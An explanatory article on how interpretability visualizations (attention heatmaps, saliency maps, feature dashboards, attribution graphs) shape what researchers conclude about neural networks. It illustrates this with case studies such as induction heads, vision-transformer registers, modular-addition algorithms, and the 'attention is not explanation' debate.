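# How Visualization Tools Shape What Interpretability Researchers Notice and Conclude

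## What the tools display and what they leave out

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Training automatically sets the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, so its builders have no written program to consult when they want to know why it gave a certain answer. They can record everything the network computes, but in a large language model even a short sentence produces millions of values, too many to read as a list. Researchers instead look at pictures, such as colored words, shaded images, pages of example texts, and diagrams of boxes and arrows. Each picture shows only part of what the network computes. The central question about these tools is when a picture justifies a conclusion about the network, and answering it requires knowing what the picture includes and omits.

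### The quantities behind the pictures

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it predicted "basketball" with a probability of 65%. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The layers contain units called neurons. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. For example, one neuron might produce 4.1 at "Jordan" and 0 at "plays".

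Other parts of the model, called attention heads, move information from one token to another. When the model processes the final "of", each head divides a total of 1 among "of" and the tokens before it, perhaps giving 0.7 to "Jordan", 0.2 to "sport" and small amounts to the rest. An attention heatmap colors words by these shares, which are called attention weights. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point out that the weights indicate where information may travel. The weights don't show what that information is or whether the answer depends on it.

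A saliency map colors parts of the input by their estimated influence on the output. The estimate often comes from a gradient, which measures, for example, how much the model's score for "basketball" would change if the numbers representing "Jordan" changed very slightly. The map doesn't show any of the steps between input and output.

Synthesized images are used to study networks that process pictures. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation of one chosen unit, under constraints that keep the result from looking like static. For a unit that responds to basketballs, the image might show an orange, pebbled surface crossed by dark seams. The method has no simple counterpart for the Jordan sentence, because words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can.

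Single neurons are often hard to read. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in an image network that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, and they found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and a leading hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rewrite a list of activations **x** as a sum:

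**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)·**d₁** + f₂(**x**)·**d₂** + f₃(**x**)·**d₃** + …

Each **d** is a feature, a fixed direction in the space of activations. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input, and **b** is a constant. Training penalizes large sums of strengths, so almost all of them are zero on any one token. At the token "Jordan", for example, the active features might represent the athlete, celebrities in general and the first name Michael. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

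A circuit is a set of connected units that carries out one behavior. An attribution graph is a drawing of features and their estimated influences for a single prompt. In their graph for the Jordan sentence, Ameisen and colleagues traced two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower the score of "football".

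### What is on the screen

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a current attention viewer built at the AI company Anthropic. The viewer opens on a scatter plot with one dot per attention head, and the user chooses what the axes measure. Clicking a dot shows texts on which that head's weights are highest. Each token's color shows the largest weight it places on any token in the text, and hovering over a token shows which tokens receive its weight. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced a public version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

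That version runs on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that also hosts feature dashboards, the standard pages for examining single features. The main parts of a dashboard are passages that activate the feature, with the responsible tokens shaded, a histogram of how strongly it activates, a list of the output words it promotes or suppresses, and usually an automated label, which is a short description written by a language model. On Neuronpedia's page for feature 20156 in layer 9 of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the most promoted words are spellings of "dashboard", with scores above 2. The page has labels from two labeling models, "dashboard" and the narrower "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". It is unclear from the page which is right.

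Labels are based on little evidence. One of Neuronpedia's methods gives the labeling model 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations and the ten most promoted words. One recent label for another Google model consists of the labeling model's working notes, including the instruction to write 3 to 20 words. This error is easy to spot, but a fluent label based on an equally weak pattern is harder to catch.

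In a circuit viewer, the nodes are input tokens, features, candidate output words, and "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Lines between nodes show estimated influence. In the interface that Ameisen and colleagues built, users can click a node to see information about its feature and gather several nodes into a named group. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* uses the same interface and adds interventions, in which the user sets a feature to a chosen value and observes how the output changes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), another toolkit, sizes and colors nodes by importance and has a slider that hides weak connections.

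### Choices between the network and the picture

A tool can show how a model processes the same sentence in terms of neurons, attention heads or features, so someone first has to choose the unit. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The smallest, with about 1 million features, had one feature for San Francisco. The middle one had two, and the largest, with about 34 million features, had eleven. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough when asked, so the lack of a feature is poor evidence that the model doesn't know something.

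What a tool displays also depends on the dataset its examples come from. Templeton and colleagues drew their example texts from public collections of web pages and documents, which contain none of the dialogues used to turn Claude into an assistant. They warn that features specific to such dialogues may not show up clearly. The Gemma 2 page described above draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. It lists the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it activates, as 0.003%, which would be about 90 tokens in a sample of that size. A newer Neuronpedia page, for a feature of a later Google model, uses 238,145 chat prompts of 512 tokens, which is nearly forty times as much text and of a different kind.

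The tool picks examples from the dataset, usually those that activate the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues printed passages from each feature's top 20 examples and put a larger random sample one click away. This is good practice, but readers see the random sample only if they click.

Thresholds determine which nodes and connections a tool draws. An unpruned attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. With default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lost about 20% of the behavior that the graph accounts for. The pruned graphs often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Similarly, *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) lets users limit its flow diagram to the few strongest attention links.

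The color scale affects what users notice. InTraVisTo draws a grid with the model's most likely word at every layer and position. The user can color it by the probability of that word, by how evenly the probability is spread across all words, or by how much a component contributed, and each choice darkens different parts of the grid. In HeadVis, a token that puts 0.9 of its attention on one word stands out. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 100 words has a maximum of 0.01 and looks almost blank, even though both tokens distribute the same total attention.

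Finally, some missing information can't be recovered by changing a tool's display settings. Dashboard histograms commonly exclude zeros, which make up nearly all of the data for a sparse feature. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations they were trained to reconstruct, so up to 35% was not represented by any feature. Attribution graphs like those in *Circuit Tracing* take the attention weights as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended where it did. Anthropic (2025) fairly qualified its claim when it released the method publicly, writing that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

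People also edit what the tools display. Ameisen and colleagues named and grouped features largely by hand, because they found human labels generally more reliable and no automatic grouping good enough. One of their groups for the Jordan sentence contains features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They disclose this and explain that these features all play a similar part in this one prompt, but a reader who sees only the finished box can't tell how varied its features are.

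### Ten examples out of ten thousand

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 passages and a unit fires on 10,000 of them. The unit's dashboard shows the ten passages on which it fires most strongly, and all ten are about basketball. The viewer has seen 0.1% of the passages on which the unit fires and none of the 990,000 on which it doesn't.

Two very different units could produce this page. One fires 10,000 times, always on basketball. The other also fires 10,000 times, but only its 300 strongest firings are on basketball. The remaining 9,700 are on legal cases, because both kinds of text mention a court. The top ten passages are about basketball for both units. Ten passages drawn at random from all the firings would almost certainly distinguish them, since the chance that the second unit yields ten basketball passages is 0.03 to the tenth power, or less than one in a quadrillion. The problem is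 therefore mostly that the page shows the top-ranked passages, and less that it shows only ten. If ten random passages were all about basketball, they would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that at least 74% of the unit's firings are about basketball.

A random sample of a unit's firings still leaves out the passages where the unit doesn't fire. If the dataset has 50,000 passages about basketball, even the first unit doesn't fire on 40,000 of them, so calling it "the basketball unit" overstates what it detects. Templeton and colleagues had another model grade roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because their meaning was straightforward, and found that the strong activations fit the descriptions well. They found it harder to measure how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present, in part because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a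 concept.

Luger and colleagues studied an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two halves of a year, which the model splits into pieces such as "1" and "776". The examples suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, and an analysis of the features involved supported this. But when the researchers tried the years one after another in a fixed sentence, the head responded strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the examples nor the feature analysis had shown.

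### Convincing, accurate and misleading

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argue that researchers should distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the network computes. They want faithfulness judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. A saliency map that highlights "Jordan" and "sport" is highly plausible, since a person would point to the same words, but it would be unfaithful if the model had ignored the name and guessed a popular sport. Researchers can't tell from the map whether that happened. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that researchers can assess faithfulness only through indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

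Plausible pictures can mislead partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. A viewer who settles on "basketball" as the explanation after three passages is likely to read an ambiguous fourth one, about a crowded court, as further support. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise a related worry that people viewing top examples may project their own concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones.

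One defense is to compare a picture or score with a null baseline, the same kind of output produced where there is nothing to find. The baseline might be a saliency map from a network with random weights, or a dashboard for a direction picked at random. If it looks as meaningful as the original, then the original's appearance is not evidence of a real finding. Sharkey and colleagues note that top examples often yield plausible explanations for arbitrary directions.

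Even a faithful picture, in which every value is correct, can lead a viewer to a false conclusion. In one text about a trip to Zambia, HeadVis showed a head placing a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and that the later head was responding partly to this information. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The heatmap displayed the weight correctly but could not show the information stored at "a", so a viewer relying on it could easily conclude that the head was doing something pointless.

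Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) where an accurate display may still mislead. Some text classifiers work in two stages. The first stage highlights a few words and the second sees only those words, so the highlighting accurately records what the second stage received. A viewer assumes that the meaning of the words decided the outcome, but the first stage could also pass on its own decision through the position or number of the highlighted words. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the pattern of highlighting alone, with the words removed. On one set of film reviews, it correctly predicted the decisions of one such system 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the second stage used the pattern, but the highlighting can't rule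 it out.

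## Findings that began with a picture

A picture may suggest a question worth testing even when it can't settle one. Several well-known results in interpretability began when researchers noticed something odd in a visualization and then designed a separate test to find out what it meant.

### The photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both scored well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs for programs that name the objects in an image. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the statistics of small image regions. The researchers made saliency maps for both with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the image's pixels by passing it backward through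 the classifier's calculations.

For one horse picture, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner naming the source of the photograph. The researchers then found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset, and the tags were distinctive of that class. This suggested that the older classifier had learned to treat the tag as a sign of a horse. Its accuracy did not reveal the problem, because a classifier that relies on the tag does well as long as the test pictures have tags too.

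Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the idea by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The second edit is more convincing. Cutting out the tag might lower a score for other reasons, such as the unnatural gap it leaves, but it is hard to see why adding one would change the answer to "horse" unless the classifier used the tag as evidence of horses.

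Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

A person found the tag by looking at individual maps, which is slow and depends on which maps they happen to open. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore also built spectral relevance analysis, a method that computes maps for all pictures in a class and automatically groups similar maps. For the older classifier's horse pictures, it produced four groups. One centered on horses with riders, another on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. A person still has to look at each group and decide what its maps have in common.

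The grouping also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to classify horses soundly. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of images that weren't square. In airplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

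### Induction heads

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied very small language models with attention heads but without the usual layers of neurons. They displayed each head's attention over the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book as a grid, with one row for each token and one column for each token it could attend to. Some heads produced lines parallel to the grid's diagonal. Hovering over the words showed that these heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next. At the first token of a repeated "Dursley", for instance, such a head would attend to the second token of an earlier "Dursley".

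The researchers guessed that these heads, which they named induction heads, search for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and make the model more likely to produce that token again. They warned that a single text, especially a famous one, is weak evidence about how a head behaves in general. So they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads attended in the same way.

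The grid shows where an induction head attends but not how it finds that position. A head in the previous layer makes this possible by copying information about each token onto the token after it. The second piece of "Dursley" then carries a record that the first piece came before it, and the induction head searches for that record. In a grid, the earlier head appears only to attend to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues call this an "object lesson" in how attention patterns can both inform and mislead.

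A second picture misled the researchers themselves. They had first examined these heads because a diagram showed unusually strong connections between them and the earlier head. After publication, they found a bug in the diagram's code. The faulty code had measured something close to the specific connection that induction heads need and had filtered out most others. The identification of the induction heads still held after the correction, but the corrected diagram showed more connections in the model, and two of the induction heads turned out to rely on a further head as well.

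Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then tested a much larger claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text, and measured it by comparing the error at the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this improvement jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

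To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could combine information about a token and the one before it. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then developed it. They also ran ablations, switching off parts of a network and measuring what changed. In small models without neuron layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational.

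Later studies support the basic finding but complicate the larger claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial sequences, while switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but still beat chance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes from ablations that a different group, function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task, drives the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. This conflicts less with the claim by Olsson and colleagues than it seems to, because they measured how error fell over ordinary text, not performance on tasks.

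*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) examines how induction heads arise in a simplified model and task. It proves that training in this setting stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In the paper's experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head.

### Bright patches in plain backgrounds

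A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. It also has a summary token, usually written [CLS], whose output represents the whole image. Attention heatmaps for these models typically show the summary token's attention weight on each patch. In one such model, DINO, these maps tended to follow the outlines of objects, and researchers built object-finding programs on top of DINO. Its successor, DINOv2, performed well on many tasks but surprisingly poorly with LOST, one of those programs.

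In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) saw isolated bright patches in plain background areas of DINOv2's maps. They found that these patches had output vectors with unusually large norms, or lengths. Most patches had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of a 40-layer model, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes.

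The researchers then trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to test what information the outlier tokens held. A probe could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. The outliers held more information about the whole image. On a benchmark of aircraft types, a probe reading one outlier token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to recognize patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

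If so, giving the model somewhere else to store this information should keep it out of the patches. They added a few blank tokens, which they called registers, and retrained. The outliers disappeared from models trained in three different ways. DINOv2's score with LOST on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4, although the score of another model, OpenCLIP, fell from 38.8 to 37.1. Registers have since become common, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four by default.

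The repaired maps look more plausible, but in the larger DINOv2 models they are still not faithful, because much of the summary token's information comes from registers, which the maps don't show. In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) recomputed the summary token's output while letting it attend only to patches or only to registers. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same result as the full model. In the two larger ones they did not, and in the largest the registers gave the closer match. For one image with a clean-looking map, the similarity between the patch-only output and the full output was −0.0092, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Lappe and Giese say that not every image is this extreme.

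What the registers store is also less clear than it first seemed. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that a register added after training also works, and suggests that registers may mainly be a place to hold very large activations. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports both roles in models that generate images. The registers with the highest norms held little information about the image, while those with moderate norms held a good deal. *Acting Through Registers* (2026), a study of models that control robots, says its evidence doesn't fully establish what such tokens encode. Adding registers removes the bright patches, but this doesn't prove the original explanation of why they were there.

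### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network first memorized its training examples, and much later it abruptly began to answer new ones correctly. To find out what it had learned, the researchers plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs as a square heatmap. The heatmap and similar plots of attention showed regular waves.

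The waves suggested sines and cosines, so the researchers broke the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input, into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies had any notable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency trace a circle when plotted against each other, so the network had in effect placed the inputs around several circles.

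Nanda and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses these circles. For numbers that wrap around at p, let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number that sets the frequency. The network represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b in the same way. It then combines them with the standard identities:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The network adds the two angles, then scores each possible answer c by cos w(a+b−c), which is largest when c is the correct sum. Adding the scores from several frequencies w makes the correct answer stand out more.

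Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced its error by 70%. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, which raised the error by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that the circles are compatible with another algorithm. They called the method above the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

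midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This needs only addition and absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply its inputs. The Pizza's score for an answer c is the Clock's score, cos w(a+b−c), multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the center, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

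On a 12-hour clock, the formulas give these scores for the correct answer:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on the last sum because 3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, although their sum is 10. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly, compared with 91.4% when it used three circles.

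The table also suggests a way to tell the algorithms apart. Only the Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues divided the score's variation among pairs with the same difference by its overall variation. A result near 0 points to the Pizza and a result near 1 to the Clock. They got 0.17 for a network whose attention weights were fixed and equal, and 0.85 for a standard transformer.

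Their other test compared the gradients of the output with respect to the two embeddings. Since the Pizza only adds the embeddings, a small change to either should affect the output in the same way, but this symmetry should break down if the network multiplies them. The similarity between the two gradients was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second. Plots of the embeddings showed circles in both networks.

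Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined this case in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two trained networks and plotted the values entering their neurons for every pair of inputs. These points should lie on the rim of a circle if a network uses the Clock, and fill a disc if it uses the Pizza. They filled a disc for both networks. The researchers repeated the analysis across hundreds of circuits and concluded that the networks use the same algorithm, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

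Their plots show the disputed step, so they are more direct evidence than scores calculated from the outputs. But Zhong and colleagues measured a large difference between the two networks, and any explanation based on a single shared algorithm has to account for it. The frequency ablations can't determine which algorithm a network uses, because both algorithms use the same frequencies.

### The pictures that led nowhere

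These cases show that looking at pictures can lead to real discoveries, but not how often it does. Four successes might have come from five striking pictures or from five hundred, and the published papers would look much the same, because a researcher who follows up an odd heatmap and finds nothing usually has little to publish. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes early work on neural networks as largely manual, with researchers examining individual neurons and reporting what they saw. It also cites recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and potentially prove wrong.

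It is also hard to say how much the pictures contributed to these discoveries. DINOv2's poor results with LOST had already suggested a problem, and Elhage and colleagues found the induction heads through a numerical measure of connections. Someone relying on numbers alone might have made the same discoveries, perhaps more slowly. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to record each pattern they decide to pursue before testing it, then report every outcome, including failures.

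## Attention heatmaps and the dispute over what they explain

The attention grids that led to induction heads suggested what a head does across a whole text. People often use a heatmap more narrowly, to explain a single prediction, and assume the brightest words are responsible for it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption and found it mostly failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that some of the tests were unfair. Both papers studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, so their results don't automatically apply to transformers.

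### From weights to a prediction

The classifiers in this dispute have three parts. An encoder turns the text into a list of vectors called hidden states, one for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a score s and converts the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + …)

For the text "what a waste", scores of 0, 0 and 2.08 become weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The layer then adds the hidden states in these proportions, α₁**h₁** + α₂**h₂** + α₃**h₃**, and a decoder turns the sum into a prediction.

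Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite this calculation in a way that makes the role of the weights clearer. Let pₜ be the decoder's score if all the attention went to word t. The score for the whole text is then a weighted average:

score = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃

Suppose the model is judging film reviews. A score of 0 means a 50% probability that the review is positive, and a score of −4.6 means 1%. The table shows two networks with the same heatmap, and what happens to each when the large weight moves from "waste" to "what":

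| Word scores for "what", "a", "waste" | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −5.75 | 1% positive | 36% positive |
| −4.6, −4.6, −4.6 | 1% positive | 1% positive |

In the top row, only "waste" counts against the film, so the answer depends heavily on the weights. In the bottom row, every hidden state already contains the verdict, so any weights give the same answer. This can happen in a recurrent network because the hidden state at "what" also holds information about the words around it. A heatmap shows 0.8 on "waste" in both cases, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

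Different weights can also give the same answer even when the words have different scores. If the scores are −6, −4 and −2, putting all the weight on the middle word gives −4, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. Longer texts allow more such combinations, and the film reviews in the IMDB dataset average 179 words.

### Rankings, shuffles and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace proposed two conditions that attention should meet if it explains predictions. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions. For comparison, they used a simple encoder that processes each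 word separately.

They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered oppositely. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. On IMDB, τ averaged 0.37 with the LSTM and about 0.65 with the simple encoder. On a 20 Newsgroups task, distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts, τ was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other with the LSTM, and again about 0.65 with the simple encoder. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on about 68 word pairs in 100, and a τ of 0.1 means they agree on 55, slightly more than the 50 expected by chance.

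Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a perfect measure of importance either. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary ranking could lower τ. But the simple encoder scored much higher on the same texts. Gradients and a third measure, the change in the prediction when a word is deleted, also generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention identifies the few most important words correctly and ranks the rest badly. This matters because people looking at a heatmap mostly notice those few words.

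To find out whether different weights change the prediction, they kept the hidden states of each text fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. They measured the change in the output by total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new class probabilities:

TVD = ½ Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ|

With two classes, a change in one class's predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.88 gives a TVD of 0.02. For many texts, the median change was small even when one word had held most of the attention.

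Next they searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged. They allowed a TVD of at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The search maximized the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the original weights α and the new weights β:

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m)

Here m is the average of α and β, and KL(α ‖ m) is the sum of αₜ · ln(αₜ/mₜ) over all words. The JSD is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when they fall on entirely different words. Moving the large weight from "waste" to "what" in the example above gives a JSD of 0.31. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD near the maximum.

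One IMDB review contains the phrase "a waste of time". The original attention heatmap highlights "waste", while the adversarial heatmap highlights "was". The model gives a 0.01 probability of a positive review with either set of attention weights, and randomly shuffling the weights changed this by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either word as the reason is misleading.

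One notable exception was a task in which the model read hospital discharge notes to recognize whether a patient had diabetes. When the model had found diabetes, moving the attention changed its prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes are very reliable signs of the diagnosis, which would make this case resemble the top row of the table. Attention can therefore affect an LSTM's prediction, but a heatmap doesn't show whether it did.

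### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison of rankings convincing. They objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights because a network's attention weights are computed by a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and picked new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any network would produce such weights.

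Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides an explanation, which doesn't have to be the only one. A classifier that combines 179 numbers into one could reach the same result in many ways, but it did use one particular set of weights. This is true, but it doesn't justify the usual reading of a heatmap. The network in the bottom row of the table did put a weight of 0.8 on "waste", but it would have given the same answer wherever the weight fell, so the attention on "waste" did not produce the answer.

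Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments are more persuasive. To test whether the models needed attention at all, they first trained LSTMs with equal weights on every word. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. On AG News, where the task is to separate business news from world news, learned attention scored 0.964 and equal weights scored 0.960. On 20 Newsgroups, the scores were 0.942 and 0.934. Because the scores were so close, Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these datasets were little use for testing whether attention explains predictions, and set them aside. This weakens some of the most striking evidence from Jain and Wallace, including the very low τ on 20 Newsgroups. On the diabetes task, however, equal weights reduced the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

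They then trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that the adversarial ones no longer looked unusual. This makes the adversarial result less impressive for those patients, but it also makes their heatmaps less reliable as explanations. If retraining alone can change which words are highlighted, a heatmap may reflect the training run more than the task.

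To produce a fairer adversary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. The second network's attention came from a trained component, as in an ordinary network. One such adversary matched the original's performance on IMDB, with an average JSD of 0.405 between their attention weights. But the trained adversaries' weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. For a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", their search had moved all the attention to one word, whereas the trained adversary put more than 0.1 on several words.

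In the last experiment, they tested whether the adversarial weights were as useful as the original ones. They trained a simple model that processes words separately and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. It achieved these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
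| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On SST and IMDB, it did worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights. The exception is Anemia, where the task is to distinguish chronic from acute cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its examples belong to one class and that a few words tend to indicate the class. The adversarial weights for this task also stayed closer to the original weights.

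This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary attention weights, because the words those weights highlight help a simple model do the same task. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM itself relied on those words, since the scores come from the simple model. In their conclusion, Wiegreffe and Pinter draw a related distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, and say that whether attention counts as explanation depends on which kind one wants. They say their adversarial networks should make anyone seeking a single faithful explanation hesitate, and that judging plausibility requires experiments with people.

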